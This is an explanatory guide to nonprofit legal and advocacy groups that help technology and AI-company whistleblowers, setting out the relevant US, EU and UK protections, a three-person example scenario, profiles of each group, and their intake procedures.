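# Nonprofit Legal and Advocacy Groups for Technology and AI Whistleblowers

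## Why an AI employee might need outside legal help

Nonprofit legal and advocacy groups for whistleblowers advise and represent people who report wrongdoing or danger at work, often for free, and some also pay clients' other costs. The main ones in the technology industry are Whistleblower Aid, the Government Accountability Project, The Signals Network, Psst, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). Specialist law firms do similar work for a fee. Most of the groups' known cases concern social media companies and government agencies. They started helping AI insiders (current or former employees or contractors of companies that develop AI systems) more recently and have done less of this work.

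An AI insider may see something dangerous that breaks no law. For example, tests may suggest that a model could help someone make a weapon, while managers prepare to release it anyway. The insider has probably signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal company information. People who leave may also have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, often in return for severance pay. Breaking either can lead to a lawsuit. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to OpenAI in 2024, concerned that its non-disclosure agreements could hinder whistleblowing, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). It is also not obvious whom to tell, because the company's lawyers represent the company and a court can order a sympathetic colleague to testify.

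The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs the *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations for insiders. AIWI says there that it often hears from people who think they can turn only to a journalist or a lawyer, or that nobody will help because no law covers their particular risk. AIWI tells them that most support organisations take people who are unsure whether anyone broke a law, provided the concern touches the public interest. But protection from retaliation (dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or other punishment for making a disclosure) depends on the wording of particular statutes.

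### What a lawyer adds

An AI employee might first need a lawyer to discuss a concern confidentially. Attorney-client privilege ordinarily prevents anyone from demanding as evidence what a client and a lawyer tell each other in confidence for the purpose of legal advice. It covers a first consultation even if the person never hires the lawyer. Conversations with friends or technical experts don't have this protection, and neither do conversations with most advocacy groups unless the employee is dealing with their lawyers. AIWI asks people who contact it to leave out every detail of their concern, because the conversation is not privileged and could come out in later legal proceedings.

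Attorney-client privilege has limits that matter to an employee holding company secrets. It covers conversations with the lawyer but not the underlying facts, so an engineer who knows of an alarming test result cannot refuse to testify about it because they also told a lawyer. Sending a company file to a lawyer does not make the file privileged. A client who repeats the lawyer's advice to a reporter usually waives the privilege, and messages sent to the lawyer from a work account may not be privileged at all. The privilege also does not protect a client who uses the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud.

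Evidence makes a disclosure credible, but copying documents may breach the employee's confidentiality agreement and, if they contain trade secrets, trade secret law. California's general whistleblower statute does not protect an employee who reveals trade secrets or lawyer-client secrets, as Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101* explains, and much of the technical material at an AI developer could count as a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does give immunity from trade secret claims to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone worried about a danger that is legal may not qualify. US courts have ruled both for and against employees who copied files as evidence, depending largely on how much they copied and how relevant it was to the report. Sometimes the best advice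 is to leave a document where it is and describe it to an agency that can demand it.

Legal protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. An employee can go to a manager, a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public, and each statute protects only some of these routes. Giving information to a state attorney general may be a protected disclosure, which means the law forbids the employer to punish the employee for making it, while giving the same information to a newspaper may be a breach of contract. It therefore matters whether the employee gets legal advice before or after disclosing. A Fordham symposium, *Whistleblowers in the Era of Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank* (2018), passed on advice that journalists should tell their sources to see an expert lawyer before taking any risk.

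### The US law in force

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices investment markets, runs a whistleblower programme that can pay informants a share of the money the government collects. A report must concern a possible violation of securities law, and danger to the public is not enough by itself, so a lawyer for an AI insider looks for a gap between what the company told investors and what it knew. *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a guide from the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, lists such gaps among the things AI employees can report, along with failure to disclose major risks. The firm adds that the programme may also cover a private company if it has filed a Form D, the notice of a securities offering exempt from registration. Insiders can file anonymously, but only through a lawyer.

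SEC Rule 21F-17, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* (eCFR), prohibits any action to impede someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule makes an exception for certain information tied to the legal representation of a client. It also allows SEC staff to speak directly with an employee who has contacted them, without the consent of the company's lawyers.

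The wording of a contract alone can break the rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022), the SEC settled with the contractor KBR in 2015 over a confidentiality agreement that employees could have read as a ban on talking to the agency. The SEC pointed to no instance of KBR stopping anyone from doing so, but KBR agreed to rewrite the agreement. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) says the SEC has since de-emphasised enforcement of the rule under the current administration. The rule is still in force, but a company with a bad contract faces less risk of enforcement than it did a decade ago.

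Rule 21F-17 protects employees' ability to report to the SEC. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects their jobs, but only if they have reported to the SEC in writing, as the National Law Review explains of the law since the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. An employee who is fired after complaining only to a manager has no Dodd-Frank claim. Those who qualify may be able to sue in federal court for reinstatement, legal fees and double back pay with interest, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections*.

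The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects internal complaints, but only about a narrow range of subjects and at certain companies. The U.S. Department of Labor lists the subjects as mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, and fraud against shareholders. The act applies to publicly traded companies, others with certain SEC reporting duties, and the contractors, subcontractors and agents of both. It covers Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, but mostly does not cover privately held AI developers with no reporting duties. Under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, an employee has only 180 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles these cases.

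California Labor Code section 1102.5 is much broader, since it applies to employers generally and to violations of any state or federal statute, or of any local, state or federal rule. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, the employee may report to a public agency, including the police, to a manager above them, or to a colleague whose job allows them to investigate or correct the problem, but the list does not include journalists. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation, but does not need proof. The state notice in CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that unsafe working conditions also count, but that part concerns the safety of employees, so the section does not cover a product that endangers outsiders without breaking any law or rule.

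SB 53, the California law on advanced AI that took effect on 1 January 2026, closes part of this gap. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main whistleblower provisions protect a "covered employee", which *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that causes harm.

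A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's own transparency rules. The employee may also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft.

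A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the issue. The developer may not punish a report to any of them or use a contract to prevent one. The whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg write in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the act also bars agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly. The statute's wording does not go that far, and a covered employee who relied on their description when talking to the press would be taking a serious risk.

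In court, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case runs and award legal fees to an employee who wins. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

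Section 1102.5 still protects everyone else at the company, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use it to report violations of the new law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking a promise about safety testing can therefore violate state law, and any employee may report it. None of this applies where federal law preempts it, a limit that has some importance because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to block state regulation of AI.

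### New York's portal for AI workers

On 17 September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) described the state as soliciting complaints. Cadwalader's *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"* (2019) had reported the portal's launch seven years earlier. James's alert offers confidentiality and the option of anonymity, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), but it offers no protection from retaliation.

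The state's new AI law does not supply any either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Whistleblower Network News reported that an earlier draft had penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for each act of retaliation. The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has ten sections, none about whistleblowers, and creates no right for individuals to sue. The attorney general enforces the act, and James announced a dedicated AI unit to do so on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

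Protection comes instead from an ordinary employment statute, section 740 of the New York Labor Law, which in one respect is better than anything most Californians have. According to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2025), it covers former employees and individual independent contractors as well as current staff. It protects them when they tell a supervisor or public body about anything they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger does not have to involve a broken law or meet a 50-victim threshold.

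But someone filling in the portal's form could easily miss that section 740 requires a person to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body. The statute waives this requirement in some cases, such as when there is imminent and serious danger, or when the person reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows and will not act. If no exception applies, an insider who went straight to the attorney general could lose protection for that report, and anonymity would help only until the employer identified them.

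A coalition of attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI after a security incident, calling on the company to ensure that employees were safe from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a letter may make a company more careful, but it doesn't give an employee legal grounds to sue.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

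Since November 2025, people have been able to use a European Commission online tool to report suspected violations of the EU's AI Act anonymously to its AI Office. According to a January 2026 account by Cleary Gottlieb, the EU Whistleblower Directive's ban on retaliation would cover such reports from 2 August 2026, so the protection should now be in force. In the United Kingdom, a general law, the Employment Rights Act 1996, protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. It also voids contract terms that would prevent such a disclosure. Stricter conditions apply to disclosures to the press.

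### One concern, three people

Suppose a privately held developer in California, large enough for all of SB 53 to apply, finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon. Managers decide to release it without further safeguards. Three people know: a risk assessor on the safety team, an engineer in the same building who maintains the computing systems, and a contractor in Kenya who helped test the model.

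| | Risk assessor | Engineer | Contractor in Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, danger that breaks no law | Yes | No | No |
| Section 1102.5, suspected violation of law | Yes | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Dodd-Frank, after a written report to the SEC | Yes | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Rule 21F-17, contract cannot block a report to the SEC | Yes | Yes | Yes, on its wording |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Not while the company is private and has no SEC reporting duties | Same | Same |

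The assessor can report the danger itself to a manager or the state attorney general without a theory about which law the company is breaking. The engineer has seen the same results but needs such a theory. A lawyer would begin with the engineer's actual duties, since SB 53's definition depends on responsibility for risk, not job title. If those duties fall outside the definition, the lawyer would next check the company's published safety framework. If the framework promises safeguards before the release of such a model, releasing it without them may violate SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports that. If the company told investors that the safeguards were in place, that may be a matter for the SEC. If neither is true, the engineer may have no protection for reporting the danger, although an engineer in New York with the same facts could rely on section 740.

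The contractor in Kenya has the least protection. SB 53 covers only employees, and section 1102.5 is a California employment law. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014), a federal appeals court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not cover a man who worked for a Siemens company in China. Rule 21F-17 is the exception, because it forbids impeding "an individual" and does not mention employment or nationality. Bishop's *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* discusses a case in which the SEC applied the rule to firms that had impeded their clients, who were not employees. The contractor can therefore report a securities violation despite a confidentiality agreement, and Cleary Gottlieb notes that non-US citizens are eligible for SEC awards. If the company then ends the contract, any remedy would probably have to come from Kenyan law. A contractor doing the same work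 from an EU country would be better placed to report a breach of the AI Act, because the Whistleblower Directive covers self-employed people as well as employees.

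## The nonprofit organisations and what each one does

The risk assessor, the engineer and the contractor in Kenya could each ask a nonprofit for free help, but no single group would suit all of them. LASST pays only for legal matters in the United States, while The Signals Network supports people anywhere in the world. Psst and LASST both started in 2024 and have focused on technology or AI from the start. The three older groups became known for government, corporate and social media cases.

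| | Founded | Main field | Countries | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Aid | 2017 | Technology, government, national security | US, and abroad with local lawyers | 2 full-time employees in 2019; 8 people on a team page from 2022 or later |
| Government Accountability Project | 1977 | Government and corporate misconduct | US | More than 30 staff, 2025 or later |
| The Signals Network | 2017 | Technology and several other sectors | Worldwide | About 40 cases in one year, 2025 or later |
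| Psst | 2024 | Technology and government | US and UK | 5 employees in 2025 |
| LASST | 2024 | AI safety | US | Not known |

Many of the recent figures come from AIWI's directory. Its entries are undated, but several mention events from 2025. Some refer to the listed organisation as "we", which suggests that the organisations supplied part of the text. The case counts are hard to compare because a case may mean one conversation at one group and two years of representation at another.

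### Whistleblower Aid

John Napier Tye, a former State Department official, founded Whistleblower Aid in 2017 with Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented him. Tye ran the department's internet freedom section from 2011 to 2014. By his account, he learned in a classified briefing that the National Security Agency was using an executive order as a loophole to collect and search Americans' emails without a warrant. He paid Zaid and another lawyer $13,000 to guide him through reporting this lawfully, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Team* page. Tye met with two inspectors general and the House and Senate intelligence committees. He published an article in the Washington Post after the government had reviewed it.

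Tye wanted to make whistleblowing easier for the next person. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Wake of MIT-Epstein News, 'Whistleblower Aid' Sees Uptick in Informants* (2019), he spent his whole inheritance, about $1.5 million by his estimate, on starting Whistleblower Aid. The money paid for an encrypted system for first contact with clients, secure devices, and advertisements in the Washington subway aimed at civil servants and members of the armed forces. In September 2019, Tye and the lawyer Kyle Gardiner were still the only full-time employees, and Tye took no salary. Several other lawyers worked without charge. Tye said the group was turning away people with "front-page disclosures" because it had too few staff.

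Tye and Zaid first had federal employees, contractors and service members in mind, according to Federal News Network's *New whistleblower non-profit looks to raise protections, lower barriers to legal resources*. Tye insisted that the group was not another WikiLeaks and would help people report wrongdoing without breaking the law. It soon took on a wider range of clients. In 2019 it represented Signe Swenson, a former MIT Media Lab employee who had told the New Yorker about the lab's financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. She was its first client to expose a university or nonprofit.

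Technology now makes up roughly half of Whistleblower Aid's cases, according to AIWI's profile of the group, *Whistleblower Aid* (2025 or later). AIWI gives no total, so the number of technology clients could be a handful or several dozen. The best-known of these clients are Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security.

Libby Liu has been chief executive since April 2021, and Whistleblower Aid's site still lists her in that post. She previously ran Radio Free Asia and created the Open Technology Fund, which pays for tools that get around internet censorship. Andrew Bakaj is chief legal counsel, according to Just Security's *Andrew P. Bakaj*. A former intelligence officer, he wrote rules against retaliation for the Defense Department and the CIA, then relied on them himself after becoming a whistleblower at the CIA. He was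 lead counsel to the intelligence officer whose 2019 complaint about Ukraine led to President Trump's first impeachment. AIWI lists Naomi Seligman as chief strategy officer. Like Tye and Bakaj, she has been a whistleblower. She was communications director to a mayor of Los Angeles and accused him of covering up sexual harassment by an aide.

American lawyers hold licences from individual states. AIWI lists the District of Columbia, Maryland, New York and Connecticut for Whistleblower Aid, and on the team page from 2022 or later only Zaid's entry mentions the last three. A lawyer licensed in Washington can write to Congress or report to the SEC on behalf of someone who lives in San Francisco. But to sue in a California court under SB 53 or section 1102.5, that lawyer would need the court's permission and a California lawyer to represent the client jointly.

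### Daniel Berulis and the labour board

Whistleblower Aid still takes government cases, some of which involve technology. Its client Daniel Berulis worked in the IT department of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency that investigates unfair labour practices. The agency's case system holds witness testimony, personal details of union members and confidential business information. On 14 April 2025 Berulis told Congress that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, might have taken data from the system. NPR reported the allegations the next day in an article that MPR News also published, *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025).

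According to Berulis, DOGE engineers arrived in the first week of March and demanded accounts with almost unlimited power to read, copy and change data. When an IT worker suggested setting up the accounts so that the engineers' activity would be recorded, IT staff were told to stay out of DOGE's way. Berulis later saw about 10 gigabytes of data, nearly all of it text, leave the agency's network. Logs that should have recorded outgoing traffic were missing, and someone had turned off monitoring tools by hand. His disclosure also described suspicious login attempts from an internet address in Russia. He and his colleagues prepared a request for help from the federal cybersecurity agency, but he said the effort was disrupted without explanation.

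Days later Berulis found an envelope taped to his door. It contained a threatening letter that referred to his decision to report the breach, and overhead photographs, apparently taken by a drone, of him walking his dog. Bakaj said he did not know who had left it and could only speculate that someone with access to NLRB systems was involved, as Clark reported in *DOGE whistleblower says he was stalked and threatened after raising alarm* (2025).

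Bakaj filed the disclosure with Congress and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which takes reports of wrongdoing from federal employees. He described the threat in a cover letter. Whistleblower Aid also provided exhibits that made the testimony public. Employees of a private AI developer cannot use the Office of Special Counsel, so a lawyer representing a whistleblower there would have to file elsewhere.

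The evidence for Berulis's account is substantial but incomplete. It includes internal records, and MPR News reported that 11 technical experts had reviewed it. Russ Handorf, a former FBI cybersecurity specialist, was one of the people who examined Berulis's technical records for NPR. He found them alarming but said that nobody could prove who was responsible without an investigation. Berulis said that he did not know what DOGE was doing with the data. The NLRB's spokesman said that DOGE had neither asked for nor received access, and that the agency had looked into the concerns and found no breach.

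The NLRB's inspector general then opened an investigation, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Labor watchdog opens investigation into DOGE whistleblower claims after NPR reporting* (2025). The investigation was still open in July 2026, when Wired published a story excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026). Wired also reported that Berulis had a minor car accident days after filing his complaint and found that someone had cut his brakes.

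*Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found no evidence that the two DOGE staff assigned to the NLRB signed in to its systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. This does not refute Berulis's allegations, which are about March. The auditors did not examine anything before 16 April because they wanted to avoid overlapping with the inspector general. NLRB officials told them that DOGE first made contact on 15 April, which contradicts Berulis, but the auditors did not test that statement.

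Wired highlighted a note in the same report saying that the NLRB deleted the two staff members' system accounts in August 2025, so the auditors could not verify how much access the accounts had. Wired went too far in concluding that GAO had no way of confirming what NLRB staff told it. GAO still had the sign-in logs for the accounts that the two used for the agency's network, and found no sign-ins. The NLRB had also created the deleted accounts only on 24 April, so deleting them could not have destroyed evidence about March.

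### Government Accountability Project

The Government Accountability Project is 40 years older than Whistleblower Aid. According to its *International Leader in Whistleblower Protection*, it has worked with more than 8,000 whistleblowers since 1977. That is roughly 160 a year, probably including many who received advice but no representation. Just Security's *Tom Devine*, a biography of the group's legal director, credits him with assisting over 7,000 whistleblowers "formally or informally".

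Louis Clark has led the Government Accountability Project since 1978, and Devine has worked there since 1979. AIWI's *Government Accountability Project* lists more than 30 staff, including lawyers and specialists in policy and communications, with Karen Gray as general counsel. The lawyers are licensed in Maryland, the District of Columbia and Florida. AIWI also describes Devine as undefeated since 2006, but this is hard to assess because it does not give the number or kind of cases.

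The group's corporate work includes the case of Eric Ben-Artzi, who lost his job after reporting internally that Deutsche Bank was misvaluing its credit derivatives. The group filed a whistleblower complaint for him. The SEC later awarded him $8 million, which he declined. The group also sues in its own name. In February 2025 it joined an association of federal employees in suing President Trump and the government's personnel office over an executive order that would allow some career officials to be fired for political reasons.

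Besides litigating, the Government Accountability Project mediates between governments and whistleblowers, helps people preserve evidence safely, and refers them to outside law firms and nonprofits. It says it has also trained tens of thousands of employees, officials and policymakers in whistleblowing law and procedure.

The group represents Charles Borges, whose case closely resembles that of Berulis. Borges was chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, which holds personal records on almost everyone in the United States. Government Accountability Project's lawyers sent the letter *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) to the Office of Special Counsel and two congressional committees. Whistleblower Network News reported his allegation that DOGE had copied agency data, including personal information, into a cloud system without the government's usual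 security protections.

Borges then resigned, saying he had been excluded and isolated after raising his concerns. His lawyer Andrea Meza said he would keep working with oversight bodies, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Social Security whistleblower who claims DOGE mishandled Americans' sensitive data resigns*. NCPSSM's *Social Security Administration whistleblower Chuck Borges on PBS NewsHour* quotes another of his lawyers, Debra Katz, complaining that the Office of Special Counsel had passed his report to a different agency without investigating it.

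On 16 January 2026 the Justice Department corrected statements it had made in court and acknowledged that DOGE personnel had mishandled data. Whistleblower Network News said this partially validated Borges's allegations. The government has made no similar admission about Berulis's.

The group has much less experience with AI companies, and AIWI acknowledges that the group lacks a strong background in technology or AI whistleblowing, though it has studied the legal protections for people at leading AI developers. The group's director of advocacy and strategy, Dana Gold, said in 2024 that employees of privately held companies like OpenAI were "very vulnerable legally", because no single law protected them for reporting the range of serious abuses. SB 53 has since improved protections for some employees in California. The group also wants a case to have some legal dimension, so it would suit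 an engineer who suspects that a company broke a safety promise better than one who is worried about a danger that is legal.

### The Signals Network

The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers since 2017 and is particularly strong at working with journalists. Its executive director, Delphine Halgand-Mishra, used to run the North American office of the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. Tyler Shultz, who helped expose the blood-testing company Theranos, sits on its board, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*.

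AIWI puts its caseload at about 40 in the year before the directory entry, with a third of them, or around 13, in technology. AIWI does not say how many of those were at AI developers. The people it has supported include Anika Collier Navaroli, a former Twitter employee, and Mark MacGann, who leaked the Uber Files, a set of the ride-hailing company's internal documents. It also arranged legal and psychological support for Daniel Motaung, who spoke out about Meta.

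The Signals Network can pay for legal representation and for needs such as temporary housing and counselling. It works across technology, AI, healthcare, finance, the environment and parts of the public sector, and sets no rule about a person's type of job. That makes it the most obvious choice of the five for the contractor in Kenya. If the company ended the contract, the network could help with the practical damage.

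### Psst

Jennifer Gibson, Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras founded Psst in September 2024. Gibson had been legal director of The Signals Network, where she worked on the MacGann and Motaung cases. Before that she spent ten years at the human rights group Reprieve, mostly working on civilian deaths in US drone strikes. Scorah had co-founded Lioness, an organisation that helps whistleblowers tell their stories, and Petras had spent much of her career starting nonprofits.

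Gibson told TIME in January 2025 that whistleblowers who came forward in a group tended to fare better than those who did so alone, an impression based on her own cases rather than a study. She also described a "first mover problem", in which several people at a company may share a concern but never find out about one another because nobody wants to speak first. Psst tries to solve this with an encrypted online deposit box called the Psst Safe. Psst's lawyers look for people who have left similar concerns there and can put them in touch if they agree.

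In one of Psst's first cases, a group of former Microsoft employees disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies while promoting the technology's ability to cut carbon emissions. Gibson said that Microsoft could not immediately tell which of them had supplied the information, so it could not target one person. This protection is limited because group members can still face retaliation after speaking out.

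Psst had five employees in 2025. AIWI's *Psst*, a profile from that year, names the three founders and a staff attorney, Kristin Brown, alongside communications consultants and a contracted security engineer. Gibson became executive director in February 2026, according to Psst's announcement, *Tech Whistleblower Support Organization Psst.org Appoints Jennifer Gibson as Executive Director* (2026). She had already led Psst's support for Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who went public in September 2025 with concerns about how Meta protected users' data. Mary Inman chairs the board.

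Psst's lawyers are licensed in California, New York and the District of Columbia, according to AIWI. Psst also works in the United Kingdom. The California licence is valuable for AI insiders because many of the leading developers are based there, and the two state laws most likely to protect their employees are California laws. Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project list no lawyers licensed in California.

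Psst says it is used to handling concerns that may not involve anything illegal, and notes that very little of AI is regulated. An engineer whose employer has broken no law or published promise could therefore still ask Psst for advice. Psst is a poor fit for someone whose case involves classified information.

### LASST

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is the only one of the five that focuses on AI safety. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator with more than 15 years of experience, founded it in 2024 and still leads it, according to AIWI's *LASST*. Its lawyers give free, privileged advice and help people find a longer-term lawyer. A separate defence fund for whistleblowers' legal costs can then help pay that lawyer.

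Whitmer's background shows in the range of litigation the fund will support. The fund covers defending an employee against retaliation and responding to a subpoena, which is a legal demand for evidence or testimony. It can also pay for affirmative impact litigation, in which a client sues to change how a company or an industry behaves, so an AI insider could also come to LASST for help bringing a lawsuit.

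LASST accepts current and former employees, contractors and others with inside knowledge, and will also consider people who support a whistleblower, such as a journalist or relative. The legal problem must be in the United States, but AIWI mentions no rule about where the person lives. The contractor in Kenya might therefore qualify if the developer sued in a California court, but probably not for a dispute under Kenyan employment law.

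### Groups with a narrower remit

An AI insider who works on a secret military or intelligence project faces different legal risks, including criminal prosecution. The Whistleblower and Source Protection Program (WHISPeR) specialises in such cases. The lawyer Jesselyn Radack founded it in 2015 and still directs it. Its team is licensed to practise law in the District of Columbia and Maryland. Its clients have included Edward Snowden, who disclosed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, and Thomas Drake, a former executive at the agency.

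The government charged Drake with espionage in 2010, and he faced up to 35 years in prison before the case collapsed the following year. According to AIWI's *Whisper*, WHISPeR represents people for free, but purely corporate whistleblowers may need to find help elsewhere. An engineer at an AI company would need some connection to government work. WHISPeR does not accept classified information, though it will represent someone whom the government suspects of disclosing it.

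In the United Kingdom, the charity Protect advises on about 3,000 cases a year, far more than The Signals Network takes on. Much of its advice is on how to raise a concern safely under UK law. Protect is not a law firm, but it can connect people with specialist lawyers. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, which AIWI describes as Germany's largest whistleblower support organisation, gives free legal advice and psychological support, mainly in cases of corporate misconduct. Both know their national laws better than a group in Washington would, although neither specialises in AI.

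### How AIWI differs

AIWI directs insiders to these organisations but does not represent insiders. It chose the groups in its directory and will help insiders decide which one fits. Its Third Opinion service puts them in touch with independent experts on AI, law or ethics. AIWI appears as OAISIS in older material.

AIWI says that most whistleblower organisations have no AI experts, which can be a serious problem when a lawyer has to judge whether a client's test result is alarming or routine. Before approaching any lawyer, an engineer could use Third Opinion to ask what checks a careful developer would make before releasing a model that is good at biology. The engineer would leave out the company's name, the model and its scores. The answer might show that the concern is weaker than it seemed, or serious enough to take further.

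Even a general question to AIWI can carry some risk, because conversations with AIWI are not privileged and the question might be one that only a few people at a company would think to ask. A person who already has a lawyer at one of the support groups can instead ask that lawyer to bring in AIWI's experts. According to AIWI's profiles of Whistleblower Aid and Psst, both are prepared to do this. Going through the lawyer is usually safer, because attorney-client privilege can sometimes extend to an expert whom the lawyer needs in order to give legal advice.

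## First contact and the choice of cases

Someone who writes to one of these groups is not yet its client. A member of the legal team reads the message, and a lawyer may then ask for more detail or arrange a conversation. The group offers help, refuses, or suggests someone else to contact. Whistleblower Aid, the Government Accountability Project and The Signals Network all warn that they represent only people who have signed a retainer, the contract that makes a person a client.

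Attorney-client privilege can already cover these first exchanges, but people seeking help are still responsible for tracking their own legal deadlines. The Government Accountability Project says in its *Online Intake Application* that a review can take up to a month. It warns that some legal claims expire after 30 days and that it will not alert applicants to a deadline while it considers their case. An engineer who lost a job two weeks ago could therefore lose a claim while waiting for a reply. The group advises applicants to ask a lawyer promptly which deadlines apply to them.

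### Before the first message

All five groups tell people not to use a work device. Psst puts this warning at the entrance to the Safe, its online deposit box, because an employer may log a visit to the site before the visitor types anything. Psst also rules out personal phones that have the employer's software on them, since it may track what the owner does.

Whistleblower Aid asks for the most caution. In *SecureDrop*, the group tells people to take a personal laptop to a Wi-Fi network with no link to them or their employer, such as one at a coffee shop in another neighbourhood. They then connect through Tor Browser, which hides a user's internet address from the sites they visit. The group suggests that anyone who thinks they are already under surveillance consider paying cash for a cheap new computer, and it tells people who cannot follow the steps exactly not to make contact at all.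 That rule may put off some people with good cases, but a careless visit could identify someone before any lawyer has read the message.

In *Why Whistleblowers Should be Wary of AI* (2026), Dave Joch, a partner at the law firm Outten & Golden, writes that a growing share of first emails are written with AI tools and contain promises of a winning case instead of the person's own story. Halgand-Mishra, in *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, tells whistleblowers to avoid chatbots altogether because nobody can be sure what happens to the conversations, though she admits that several people found The Signals Network because ChatGPT recommended it. Employees of an AI developer have another reason to be careful if the chatbot belongs to their employer.

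### Five ways in

| | Route | Name needed at first | Stated waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Aid | SecureDrop, through Tor Browser | No | Usually within two weeks for a refusal |
| Psst | The Safe, or the messaging app Signal if urgent | No | Aims for three business days |
| The Signals Network | Signal or encrypted email | No | None found |
| LASST | Email, preferably encrypted | Not stated | None found, but quick for urgent cases |
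| Government Accountability Project | Online application | Yes | Up to a month |

Whistleblower Aid asks people at first contact for a summary of the wrongdoing in date order, the company or official responsible, their own job, and how they learned of the matter. It also asks whom they have already told, whether anyone has retaliated, and whether any legal proceedings are under way. People in a hurry can add a Signal number, but the group will not call someone who leaves a number without describing the problem.

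A person can stay anonymous while Whistleblower Aid decides whether to take their case. They must prove who they are before signing a retainer, because the group says it cannot advise or represent anyone whose identity it has not verified. If it declines the case, it deletes the person's messages 30 days after telling them.

LASST asks for much less information than Whistleblower Aid. AIWI tells people to create a new Proton Mail account and send only a very high-level description, enough information for LASST to reply, and times when they could talk. They should leave out anything that might breach a duty of confidentiality to their employer. This suits an AI insider worried about a danger that breaks no law, because that person may not have immunity from trade secret claims. That insider should be careful with Whistleblower Aid's longer list of questions. "My employer is about to release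 a model despite a serious safety result" is enough to begin a conversation, without the model's name or its scores.

The Signals Network also lets people write directly to its lawyers. According to AIWI, it asks them for a short timeline, the help they need and what they hope to achieve, and can hold the first consultation anonymously. The group's *How we support whistleblowers* says it treats communications with clients seeking legal advice as privileged and everything else as only confidential, which gives less protection in court. People therefore have good reason to make clear that they want legal advice.

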